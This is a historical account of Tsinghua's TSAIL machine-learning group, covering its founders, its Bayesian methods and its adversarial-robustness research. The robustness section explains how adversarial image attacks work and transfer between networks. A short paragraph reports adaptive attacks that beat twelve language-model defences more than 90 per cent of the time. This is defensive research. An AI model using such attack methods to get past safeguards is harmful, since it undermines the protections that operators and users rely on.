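# The History of Tsinghua's TSAIL Group under Zhu Jun and Zhang Bo

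## How Zhang Bo and Zhu Jun built the group

The Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning group (TSAIL) is a machine learning group in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhu Jun, a professor in the department, leads it. He built it with Zhang Bo, his doctoral supervisor and one of the earliest researchers in China to work on artificial intelligence.

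The group owes its reputation to work on Bayesian learning, adversarial robustness and diffusion models. Bayesian learning starts from a probability distribution over possible models and updates it with data. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate when someone slightly alters its inputs to fool it. Diffusion models learn to generate images or videos by removing noise step by step. On his *About me* page at Tsinghua University, Zhu lists software from each area: the ZhuSuan library for Bayesian deep learning, the Ares library for measuring robustness, and, for diffusion, DPM-Solver, which speeds up sampling, and Vidu, a video generator.

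### Zhang Bo

Zhang, born in 1935 in Fuqing, Fujian province, entered Tsinghua in 1953 to study electrical engineering. Three years later the government wanted new programmes there in computing and automatic control, and the university formed a class of ten, including Zhang, by taking one student from each of ten electrical engineering classes. In September 2026 he told pupils at his old secondary school that the university had made the choice, though it shaped the rest of his life. Zhang Liqing (2026) reported the visit for a Fujian news site in *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程*. Zhang Bo graduated in 1958 from the automatic control department, the forerunner of today's computer science department, and joined the staff the same year.

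Zhang Bo turned to AI in 1978, when he was in his forties, together with his younger brother Zhang Ling, who later directed an AI institute at Anhui University. Few people in China thought the subject had prospects. Zhang Bo recalled that control engineering had become too mature for his taste and that he liked problems nobody could yet state clearly. He was a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois from 1980 to 1982, and the brothers collaborated by airmail because they could not afford the telephone. A letter and its reply took twenty days. They wrote in small characters on thin paper to save postage. According to Zhang Liqing, quotient space theory came out of this correspondence.

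The theory formalises how people tackle a problem too large to take in at once, by solving a rough version first and filling in the detail later. The brothers write a problem as (X, f, T), where X is a set of elements, f is their attributes, and T is the structure that relates the elements to one another. An equivalence relation sorts the elements into classes, and the solver treats each class as a single element. Mathematicians call this smaller set a quotient set, which gives the theory its name. For example, a robot might have to find its way across a campus of 100 buildings with 100 rooms each. If rooms in the same building count as equivalent, the map shrinks to 100 points, with a link wherever a passage joins two buildings. If no chain of links leads to the goal, no route through the rooms exists either, and the search can stop. If a chain does exist and runs through five buildings,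 the robot has only their 500 rooms to search, so it examines at most 600 items instead of up to 10,000. But a route on the coarse map can fail on the detailed one, because the way into a building may open on a wing with no way through to the exit. The robot then has to try another chain, and a bad choice of classes can cancel the saving.

Much of the theory concerns this movement between levels. Tsinghua University's *张钹院士简介*, an official biography, credits Zhang with working out how to describe a problem at different grain sizes, convert one description into another, and analyse the computation involved. It also mentions work on neural networks, including a method for building them from the top down.

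Zhang directed Tsinghua's State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems and sat on the robotics expert group of the state's "863" high-technology programme. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him an academician in 1995. He already had a laboratory and considerable standing when he met Zhu, the student who would build TSAIL with him. His later honours, according to a World Robot Conference speaker's biography, include an honorary doctorate from the University of Hamburg in 2011, the China Computer Federation's lifetime achievement award in 2014 and the top Wu Wenjun prize for AI in 2019. His best-known theory was about search and reasoning, while the statistical learning found throughout the group's papers came mostly with Zhu.

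### Zhu Jun

Zhu was born in January 1983 and grew up in a farming village in Funan county, Anhui, where the Huai river floods regularly. His elder sister left school so that her brothers could stay in school. He entered Tsinghua in 2001 and chose computer science because a schoolteacher persuaded him to. According to the computer science department's alumni newsletter, he had not known how to start a computer before then. He stayed on campus through nearly every vacation and worked in the library to support himself.

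Zhu Jun earned his bachelor's degree in 2005, his master's in 2007 and his doctorate in 2009, all at Tsinghua. He writes in *Short Biography* that Zhang Bo was his thesis advisor. Zhu had trained in processor design and hardware as an undergraduate, but moved to AI for graduate study because he liked it better.

Zhu got much of his early research training at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory. A chance opening in 2004 led to a six-month internship there, and he stayed for more than three years. His 2012 slides about his career, *How Did I Get Here?*, list a series of papers from this period on extracting structured information from web pages, beginning with one at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2005. According to the alumni newsletter, he was the first undergraduate in China to publish at a top machine learning conference.

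In 2007 the Chinese government paid for Zhu to visit Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Eric Xing ran the Sailing Lab in the Machine Learning Department. Carnegie Mellon invited him back in 2008. Zhu made both visits while he was Zhang's doctoral student in Beijing. After finishing his doctorate, he returned to Carnegie Mellon to work with Xing as a postdoctoral researcher and project scientist from 2009 to 2011, and in 2010 he also spent time with Li Fei-Fei's group at Stanford. Xing's influence on the group's early papers is easy to see.

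Zhu came back to Tsinghua in September 2011 and became an associate professor that November. There are two accounts of why he returned.

In the earlier version, from the 2012 slides, Zhang persuaded Zhu "to believe in the bright future", and Zhu interviewed, got the offer and looked nowhere else. The other version appeared a decade later in the alumni newsletter, which took it from the university's official social media account. In that one, Zhu had the chance of a job at Carnegie Mellon and was undecided when an American student asked him what Tsinghua, as China's leading university, had contributed to computer science. Zhu could not answer. Most of the original work he could think of came from other countries, and he concluded that China might need him more than America did.

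Both accounts are probably true. The slides are better evidence of how the move came about, because Zhu wrote them within about a year of it and named the man who persuaded him. The newsletter included the student's question in a profile of two academics who had just joined the Communist Party, where a patriotic motive was the natural one to give, and its version of the decision leaves Zhang out. But the question itself sounds like a real memory, because it is slightly embarrassing for Zhu and for the university that printed it.

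Zhu rose quickly after that, and he kept ties to Pittsburgh for several years. The table lists his main posts. Most of the dates come from the newsletter and his list of *Professional Activities* at Tsinghua University.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2011–2018 | Associate professor, Department of Computer Science and Technology |
| 2014–2018 | Deputy director, State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems |
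| 2015–2018 | Adjunct faculty, Machine Learning Department, Carnegie Mellon |
| From July 2018 | Professor, Department of Computer Science and Technology |
| From 2018 | Co-founder and chief scientist, RealAI, an AI security company |
| From 2019 | Director, basic theory centre, Tsinghua Institute for AI |
| From 2020 | Director, Tsinghua-Bosch Joint Center for Machine Learning |
| From 2021 | Chief scientist of machine learning, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
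| By August 2021 | Assistant director, Tsinghua Laboratory of Brain and Intelligence |
| From March 2022 | Bosch AI professor |

He also became an associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals. The engineering society IEEE made him a fellow in its 2023 class, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did the same in 2024.

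### The group, its name and its students

The group began with a few people. Zhu's 2012 slides list six students and don't name the group. By then he was leading a team in a project of the "973" programme, the state's main scheme for basic research, and thought he was probably the youngest team leader in it. He thanked the academician Xu Zongben for not choosing people by their titles alone.

One of the six, Xu Minjie, provides the earliest firm date. Xu wrote a bachelor's thesis on image segmentation under Zhang and a colleague, then started a doctorate in the department in September 2010. Xu's *Short Biography* (2015), on Tsinghua University's site, says Xu continued to work on image segmentation until November 2011 and then joined "Prof. Jun Zhu's machine learning group". Zhu's appointment began that same month, so the group existed in practice from his first weeks in the job.

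The group was probably using the name TSAIL by about 2016. Its home page, the Tsinghua SAIL Group's *Research Overview*, spells the name out as "Statistical Artificial Intelligence & Learning" and carries news items from August 2015 to January 2016, although someone could have added the heading later. Neither the home page nor Zhu's biography gives a founding date or explains the name. It resembles that of Xing's Sailing Lab, where Zhu had worked on and off for four years, and may have been modeled on it, but neither source makes that connection.

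Zhu writes on his research page that he leads the group, but elsewhere he signs as its co-director without naming the other director.

Zhang in effect offered students and a laboratory for the research programme that Zhu had brought back from Pittsburgh. The two jointly supervised Xu, who moved under this arrangement from image segmentation to latent variable models, which infer hidden structure behind the data, and to Bayesian methods that let the size of the model grow with the data. The collaboration soon produced results, and Zhu's slides from 2012 list a paper by Xu, Zhu and Zhang at that year's NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), on filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

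Chen Jianfei was Zhu's doctoral student, and the newsletter describes Zhang as his adviser's adviser. Chen won a gold medal in the national informatics olympiad, then earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2014 and his doctorate there in 2019. Early in the doctorate he believed that research meant coming top of a leaderboard, and he got stuck. He credits Zhu's patience with getting him unstuck. He spent part of his doctorate at Oxford, and after two years as a postdoc at Tsinghua he became an assistant professor in the department in August 2021. Like Zhu, he had spent time abroad before the department hired him.

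Zhu and Chen joined the Communist Party together on 3 November 2022, at a meeting of the Party branch of the intelligent technology laboratory. Zhang, then 87, spoke at the meeting. He said people often asked him what had satisfied him most in life, and he told them it was the eighty-odd doctoral students he had trained. He said Zhu was among those he was most satisfied with. He asked the two new members to make the whole team the best, not only themselves.

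### Department, laboratory and institute

TSAIL's members use several affiliations, but only the computer science department is an employer in the ordinary sense. It appointed and promoted Zhu, and it enrols his doctoral students. The state key laboratory, which Zhu and Zhang have both helped to run, is part of the department. On his first slide in 2012, Zhu listed himself as an associate professor in both. The department also has its own small AI institute, which Zhu headed by October 2022. It is separate from the similarly named Tsinghua Institute for AI, which is university-wide.

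The university-wide institute opened on 28 June 2018, as Guo and Yu (2018) reported in *AI education booms as China cultivates talent*. Zhang became its dean, and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, took charge of its academic committee. The university announced the institute and these appointments at a joint symposium with Google. Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor* describes a programme of fundamental theory and interdisciplinary work, with Google, Tencent and the search company Sogou among the partners. Other Chinese universities already had specialist AI departments or institutes, as Boynton (2018) pointed out in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, even though one ranking by publications placed Tsinghua second in the world in the field.

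The institute works largely through research centres, which professors run while keeping their departmental posts. The centre for basic theory, the one that concerns TSAIL, opened on 13 May 2019 with Zhu as director, and at the opening Zhang set out what he called third-generation AI, a programme for making systems easier to understand and harder to fool, according to China Daily's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019). Zhu promised recruits from around the world a relaxed academic environment and planned an open international meeting every year. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on Big Data Intelligence* (2019) records that a centre for big data intelligence followed that September. The institute later set up a centre for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and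 drew its director and both deputy directors from the computer science department.

TSAIL has used the institute more as an affiliation and a platform than as its base. The institute gave Zhang a university-wide position from which to argue for basic theory, and it gave Zhu a centre to direct. The Tsinghua Laboratory of Brain and Intelligence's *Jun Zhu* (2021) still listed him as the centre's director in August 2021, and he later became the institute's deputy dean. Zhang stepped back to honorary dean between September 2019 and November 2022. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center* lists the computer scientist Zhang Yaoxue, who is not known to be related to Zhang Bo, as director.

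On his research page, Zhu thanks the 973 programme, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a national scheme for young researchers, two Tsinghua programmes and the university's national laboratory for information science for funding his research. He doesn't list the institute, but he probably wrote the list before it existed, since he describes talks from 2016 as recent on the same page. The list therefore doesn't show whether the institute paid for any research later.

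Industry money came from Bosch, the German engineering company. On 6 March 2020, early in the pandemic, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Renningen in Germany signed a five-year agreement by video link to set up the Tsinghua-Bosch Joint Center for Machine Learning. It was Tsinghua's first online signing of this kind. The centre had a budget of 50 million yuan, about 7.2 million dollars, and Bosch promised another 5 million yuan to support AI professors in the department, according to Tang (2020), in *Bosch, Tsinghua University to Research AI Together*. Zhu became director of the centre and, two years later, Bosch AI professor. The published figures cover the whole centre, so TSAIL's share is unknown. The topics in the agreement suited the group well, and it had already built a library for one of them, probabilistic programming, which means writing statistical models as computer programs.

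In April 2024 Tsinghua founded another body, the College of AI, under Andrew Yao. According to the university's page on the college, it does research on the core foundations of AI and trains top students. The research overlaps heavily with what the institute set out to do in 2018, and the university has not made the boundary between the two very clear. Zhu, TSAIL's leader, did not move to the college. His own page, which he updated after Vidu launched that April, still lists him as a professor in the computer science department.

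## Bayesian learning, from topic models to the ZhuSuan library

### Margins and probabilities

At Carnegie Mellon, Zhu worked on combining two kinds of machine learning that researchers had mostly kept separate. A Bayesian model describes how the data arose, including the parts nobody observed, so it handles missing information well and provides a measure of how uncertain its answers are. But a model that describes data well may still predict labels badly. For example, a model that captures the subject matter of thousands of emails in detail can fail to pick out the few words that identify spam.

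A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary between labelled examples that leaves the widest gap, or margin, on either side, without using the description. Only the examples nearest to the boundary affect where it lies. SVMs predict labels well, but the standard version gives a single boundary without probabilities and has no obvious place for hidden variables or prior knowledge.

Tommi Jaakkola and colleagues had proposed a bridge in 1999, which they called maximum entropy discrimination. Their method learns a distribution p over boundaries and predicts with the average. It minimises

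KL(p || prior) + C × (total margin shortfall)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much p differs from the prior and is zero only when the two are identical. The second term adds a penalty for every training example that the averaged prediction fails to get right by a set margin, and the constant C sets the weight of the penalty. The ordinary SVM is a special case.

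*Maximum Entropy Discrimination Markov Networks* (Zhu and Xing, 2009) extended this to outputs with many linked parts. In a scanned word, for example, how a letter is best read depends on its neighbours, so a program has to score whole words. Max-margin Markov networks already did so with a single set of weights. Zhu and Xing learned a distribution over the weights and required the correct answer to outscore every wrong one on average, by a margin that grows with the number of wrong labels. With a standard normal prior, the method reduces to a max-margin Markov network, so any gain has to come from a different prior. They used a Laplace prior, which shrinks the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.

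They tested it on scanned characters and on a problem Zhu had worked on at Microsoft, extracting product names, images, prices and descriptions from web pages. The Laplace version made the fewest errors on the characters. On the web pages it beat most other methods, especially with little training data, but only matched a non-Bayesian max-margin method that also favours small weights. Averaging over many models therefore probably helped less there than the margin and the preference for small weights.

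Zhu and Xing called their approach "Bayesian-style" because it learned a distribution without using Bayes' theorem. Zhu incorporated the theorem a few years later.

### MedLDA

The combination was more useful in models that rely heavily on hidden variables to represent meaning, such as topic models. The standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a probability distribution over words. An article on a football club's debts might be 60 per cent sport and 40 per cent finance. LDA uses only the words in the documents to infer the topics, their proportions in each document and the topic behind each word.

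LDA also ignores any labels the documents have. The usual remedy was to fit LDA first and then train an SVM on the topic proportions, but topics learned without the labels may reflect distinctions irrelevant to the task. For example, LDA might sort film reviews into westerns and comedies when the task is to predict the rating.

Zhu, Ahmed and Xing (2009), in *MedLDA*, fitted the topics and the classifier together. Their objective adds up how poorly the topics explain the words, how far the classifier's weights move from their prior, and a penalty for documents that miss the margin. For a document d and every wrong label, the constraint is

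E[score of the true label − score of the wrong label] ≥ 1 − ξ_d

where E is the average over the learned distribution and ξ_d is the shortfall that the penalty charges for. Training alternates between the topics and the classifier. A document that the classifier places comfortably on the right side has no effect through this constraint. A document near the boundary does: it shifts the topic assignments of all its words towards topics that favour the true label.

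The effect was visible in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online postings in 20 categories. With 110 topics, MedLDA represented the computer graphics postings mainly with two of them, while LDA spread the same postings over many similar topics.

The classification experiments compared MedLDA with LDA followed by an SVM and with two earlier topic models that use labels, supervised LDA and DiscLDA. MedLDA did best at separating postings on atheism from postings on religion. It also did best at sorting postings into all 20 groups when it had about 80 topics or more. Zhu and colleagues reported these results as relative improvement over LDA with an SVM, not as raw accuracy, so a rise from 60 to 66 per cent would count as a 10 per cent improvement.

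The 20-way test is better evidence than the two-way test, which handicapped supervised LDA by making it treat the labels as the numbers 0 and 1 and split its predictions at 0.5. On a second data set, of rated film reviews, MedLDA was only slightly ahead of supervised LDA, and mostly when both had 15 topics or fewer. Both did better than a linear model on raw word frequencies, which had a predictive R² (the share of the variation in ratings that it explained) of 0.458.

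MedLDA also trained quickly, taking about as long as LDA with an SVM on the two-way task and much less time than supervised LDA. Because MedLDA uses a margin, it doesn't have to make label probabilities sum to one, a requirement that complicates every step of the calculation for a fully probabilistic classifier.

### RegBayes

MedLDA suggested a general method of inferring a posterior while penalizing it for poor predictions. Zhu, his Tsinghua colleague Chen Ning, and Xing developed this method in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) and called it regularized Bayesian inference, or RegBayes.

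They began by writing Bayes' rule as an optimization problem. Let q be any distribution over models. The Bayesian posterior is the q that minimises

KL(q || prior) − E_q[log likelihood]

The first term keeps q near the prior and the second rewards models that make the data probable. To see why the answer is the posterior, write both terms as one average over q:

E_q[log q − log(prior × likelihood)]

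By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood equals the posterior times p(D), the overall probability of the data. The expression is therefore KL(q || posterior) − log p(D). Since p(D) doesn't depend on q, the expression is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens when q is the posterior.

RegBayes adds a penalty on q to this objective. Suppose there are only two models, with posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The first has a prediction loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0, and the penalty is 2 times the average loss. The best q is then proportional to

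posterior × exp(−2 × loss)

This gives the first model 0.8 × 0.135, or about 0.108, and leaves the second at 0.2. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.35 and 0.65, so the first model, which the data had favoured four to one, is now less likely than the second. The quantity being minimised is about 1.18 for this q, leaving out the constant log p(D). It would be 1.60 for the ordinary posterior, all from the penalty, and 1.61 if all the probability were on the second model, all from the divergence.

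Actual margin penalties are not simply proportional to the loss, but Zhu and colleagues proved that the solution keeps this exponential form under fairly general conditions. Solving a second optimization problem gives the numbers in the exponent.

If the penalty depends only on the model, RegBayes amounts to a new prior, but if it also depends on the data, there may be no prior and likelihood that would give the same answer through Bayes' rule. RegBayes can also be more practical than choosing a better prior, because people find it hard to express what they know as a prior over thousands of dimensions and often find it easier to say how the finished model should behave.

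The drawback is that q no longer has its usual meaning. In the example, 0.65 is not the probability that the second model is true given the data. The three also warned that RegBayes posteriors might be inconsistent, meaning that they could fail to converge on the truth however much data is available, and left that question for later work.

Their main example was the infinite latent support vector machine, which describes each item by hidden yes-or-no features and trains an SVM on them at the same time. The prior allows any number of features but expects only a limited number to be active, so nobody has to fix the number in advance. On 3,411 Flickr photographs of 13 kinds of animals, it classified 53.3 per cent correctly, compared with 50.0 per cent when the features were learned first and the SVM afterwards. An earlier max-margin model reached 53.8 per cent, but only after a search for the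 best number of features, which was 40. On a second dataset, of television frames, joint training brought almost no gain in accuracy.

In practice, the "infinite" number of features was capped at 300 because the approximate algorithm required a limit. By 2012, Zhu was presenting topic models, relational models and his matrix work with Xu and Zhang as members of one RegBayes family.

### Scale and ZhuSuan

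All these methods needed a lot of computing. Bayes' rule divides by p(D), a sum over every possible model, and for most interesting models nobody can calculate that sum exactly. Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and search for the member closest to the posterior. They are usually fast, but the approximation can be no better than the best member of that family. Monte Carlo methods draw random samples whose distribution approaches the true posterior as the number of steps grows, but the classic versions go through the whole data set at every step. With a million examples and 10,000 steps, that is ten billion likelihood evaluations.

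In *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014), Zhu, Chen Jianfei, Zhang Bo and colleagues surveyed the ways around this. They admitted that practitioners found Bayesian methods too slow even for small problems. The main remedies were to split the work across machines and to use a small random sample of the data at each step. A sample of 100 examples would cut the ten billion evaluations to one million, but make each step noisier. *Max-Margin Nonparametric Latent Feature Models for Link Prediction* (2016) applied a stochastic algorithm to max-margin models that predict links in large networks.

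Zhu and colleagues also argued that Bayesian methods would matter more as models grew. They reasoned that model capacity was growing faster than the useful information in data sets, so large networks would overfit unless restrained. The argument was sensible in 2014, but most people who train large networks still use a single set of weights and control overfitting by other means.

For deep networks, the group built ZhuSuan, an open-source library named after the Chinese abacus. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted to spare researchers from deriving and debugging inference equations by hand for each new model. They also thought ordinary neural networks were easy to fool partly because these networks did not represent uncertainty.

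Suppose someone wants to predict a yes-or-no label from a list of measurements. With ZhuSuan, the user writes:

- the model, which draws a weight for each measurement from a normal distribution, turns the weighted sum into a probability and draws the label from it;
- an approximate posterior, for example a separate normal distribution for each weight, with a mean and spread that training can adjust;
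- a short function that adds up the log probabilities of the weights and labels.

The user also picks a method of estimating gradients, since a method that suits continuous hidden variables may not work for discrete ones. The library turns all this into a loss function, which Google's TensorFlow software minimizes by gradient descent, as it would for any neural network. In this example the loss is an estimate of KL(q || prior) − E_q[log likelihood], the same objective RegBayes started from, with q restricted to a family of distributions that the computer can handle. The deterministic part of a model can be any TensorFlow operation, including a deep network.

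ZhuSuan could also draw samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the current parameter values as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and follows its path over a landscape defined by the posterior. The library ran many chains in parallel and could tune the step size automatically. It left out the No-U-Turn Sampler, a popular way to set the length of each path, because different chains would need different numbers of steps and TensorFlow's fixed computation graphs made that awkward.

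Two other Python libraries, PyMC3 and Edward, did similar work. When a variable changed from hidden to observed, both libraries internally copied and altered the computation graph, and Edward had trouble doing this for models that contain loops. ZhuSuan ran the user's model function again with the new observations. Its parts also worked separately, so users could apply its inference code to models written elsewhere. Shi and colleagues compared the three libraries on features, not speed or accuracy, so their paper makes a good case for the design but doesn't show that ZhuSuan gave better answers.

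Zhu's page at Tsinghua University still describes ZhuSuan as a TensorFlow library. The group built Tianshou, its later library for reinforcement learning, on the rival framework PyTorch. The group's *Publications* page highlights Tianshou but not ZhuSuan. ZhuSuan probably lost users as researchers moved to PyTorch, and its dependence on TensorFlow, which was convenient in 2017, would have made it hard to adapt.

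The group continued to work on deep generative models, which use neural networks to produce new data. One of ZhuSuan's examples was a variational autoencoder, which uses a network to turn a short list of random numbers into an image. Li Chongxuan, Zhu, Zhang and others developed Triple-GAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generator's output from real data. Triple-GAN adds a classifier as a third network. The journal version came out in 2022.

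The group also kept publishing Bayesian papers, including one in 2022 on a faster approximation for deep networks and one in 2023 on data unlike the training set. By then Li had also co-authored Analytic-DPM, which applied probabilistic inference to diffusion models.

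## Adversarial robustness and the turn to AI safety

By 2017 the group was also studying how attackers fool neural networks, a problem ZhuSuan's developers had in mind too. An adversarial example is a picture altered to fool a network, and the change can be too small for people to notice.

### Why small changes add up

Even a very simple model can fail this way. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker who can shift each input by at most 0.01 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each shift reduces the total by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 1,000 reduce it by 1. A picture that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the classifier no longer labels it "cat". If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 levels in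 an ordinary image file.

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by only about 0.03. The attacker does better by choosing the direction of every shift, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the general rule that the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each shift, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 inputs.

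A linear function often approximates a deep network well enough near any given picture. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the error. An iterative version takes many small steps and recalculates after each one.

### The 2017 competition

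Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences for the 2017 NIPS conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted 91 attacks that tried to cause any error, 65 that tried to produce a particular wrong label, and 107 classifiers meant to resist them. The organisers ran the attacks against the classifiers on 5,000 unpublished images and capped the attacks' changes at between 4 and 16 brightness levels out of 255. Attackers could neither inspect the defences nor send them trial images.

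TSAIL came first in all three tracks. Its defence classified 95.3 per cent of the attacked images correctly, compared with 92.4 per cent for the runner-up. Its general attack succeeded 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the next team, and its targeted attack succeeded 40.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent. The team consisted of Zhu, his colleague Hu Xiaolin, and Dong Yinpeng, Liao Fangzhou, Liang Ming and Pang Tianyu.

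Since the attackers could not see the defences, they had to build adversarial examples on networks of their own and hope that the examples would fool others too. Iterative attacks were bad at this. They almost always fooled the network they were built on, but they exploited quirks that other networks did not share. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, got around the problem by keeping a running total of the gradients, the numbers that show how the error responds to each pixel:

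new total = μ × old total + current gradient / its overall size

The attack then moves each pixel one small step in the direction of the total's sign. The constant μ sets how much of the previous total to keep, and the team used 1 for its general attack. Keeping past gradients reduces the influence of a direction that appears only briefly. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are in the ratio 3, −1 and 2. The ordinary method brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again. With momentum, the totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the pixel gets brighter at every step.

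Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, and tried them on its successor, Inception v4. The one-step method fooled the successor 28.2 per cent of the time, the ordinary iterative method 22.8 per cent and the momentum method 48.8 per cent. The momentum examples fooled networks that had already trained on adversarial examples only 8 to 15 per cent of the time. For the competition, the team therefore attacked eight networks at once by combining their final scores, reasoning that an image that fools many networks will probably fool another.

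This did not work for targeted attacks, which the team found did not transfer at all. For those, it attacked a few widely used networks, in effect betting that many opponents had built their defences on them. The method was also soon surpassed. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), a version that also resized and padded the image at random had an average success rate of 73.0 per cent against a set of the competition's top defences and official baselines, compared with 66.4 per cent for the winning attack.

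The winning defence cleaned each image before passing it to the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, had first trained a denoising network in the usual way, by making the cleaned picture match the original pixel by pixel. It removed much of the noise, but the errors it left behind grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until they changed the answer. They then trained the denoiser to minimise

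| f(cleaned picture) − f(original picture) |

where f is the output of one of the classifier's top layers. The classifier itself stays fixed, and training needs no labels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for attacks that change pixels by up to 16 levels. The last row is for a denoiser that matches the classifier's final scores. The competition entry matched the features one stage earlier.

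| Defence | Unaltered images | Attack built on the same classifier | Attack built on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-matching denoiser | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Training on adversarial examples from several networks | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser guided by the classifier | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The denoiser needed only 30,000 original photographs, from which the team made 210,000 altered ones. It also worked on kinds of objects that were not in its training data. Its cleaned pictures contained more noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that it removed part of the attack and added a pattern that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

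An attacker who knows about the denoiser can account for that pattern. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and ran a standard iterative attack on it. With changes of only 4 levels, the attack reduced accuracy to zero and could produce any chosen label every time.

Liao and colleagues had called some of their tests "white-box", which normally means that the attacker knows everything, but conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" was the proper term because these attacks ignored the defence. They also argued that attackers in practice seldom know a system's details. Athalye and Carlini answered that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence. Their argument was stronger, and the competition results had already given it some support. The competition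 ranked defences by their average results, although an attacker needs only one method that works. The winning defence got only 11.8 per cent right against the most effective attack on it, while the entry in 24th place never fell below 53.6 per cent against any attack.

### Ares and its benchmark

The group then worked on measuring robustness properly. According to Zhu's page at Tsinghua University, it released Ares (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety) with a paper for the 2020 computer vision conference CVPR. An early version of the paper, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), compares 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for ImageNet and eight for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

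Five of the attacks used full access to the model and were adapted to its defence where necessary. Four were transfer attacks of the kind used in the competition. Another four could query the model up to 20,000 times and use its output probabilities, and two could use only its predicted label. Dong and colleagues included several defences that other researchers had already broken, because they wanted to see how these behaved under different attacks. They did not include the group's own denoiser.

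Most earlier papers had reported accuracy for one size of change to the image. Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the size of the change, and also against the number of steps or queries the attacker used. They varied the size because it can change which model ranks higher. PGD-AT and TRADES are two forms of adversarial training, which trains a model to classify adversarial examples generated during training. Against attackers with full access to the model, TRADES was more accurate when pixels could change by 0.05 of the brightness range, but PGD-AT was more accurate at 0.15. Plotting accuracy against steps or queries distinguishes a model whose accuracy collapses after 10 steps from one that stays accurate for 100, even if both eventually fall to zero.

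The flip is a good reason to use curves, but a weaker reason to choose PGD-AT. People can often see a change of 0.15, which is about 38 brightness levels, so TRADES still looks better against subtle attacks.

These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8 levels. The iterative attack has full access to the model, while NES and NAttack only query it.

| Defence | No attack | Iterative attack | NES | NAttack |
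|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| ADP, an ensemble of varied networks | 94.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Adversarial training was clearly the strongest defence overall. It also protected models against kinds of change they had not been trained on, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures and took a lot of computing time. Random noise worked well against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, because the noise made those estimates poor. NAttack, which searches for a distribution of successful changes without estimating a gradient, was much more effective against this defence, so testing only against NES would have made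 it look far safer than it was.

The group's own methods did not do especially well in the benchmark, which makes the results easier to trust. Those methods included ADP and a momentum attack that transferred better than the plain iterative attack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), took a simpler approach. It set up a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, which tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, and restricts the kinds of defence that may enter. A fixed test makes models easy to compare but shows less about how they fail. The group kept its robustness curves in ARES-Bench, the successor described in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), and added natural changes, such as image corruption and unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

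By 2025 much of the debate over robustness had moved to language models, where no simple limit on pixel changes defines what an attacker may do. Researchers still often tested defences against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had beaten 12 recent language-model defences by adapting their attacks to each one, and that the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences.

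### Third-generation AI

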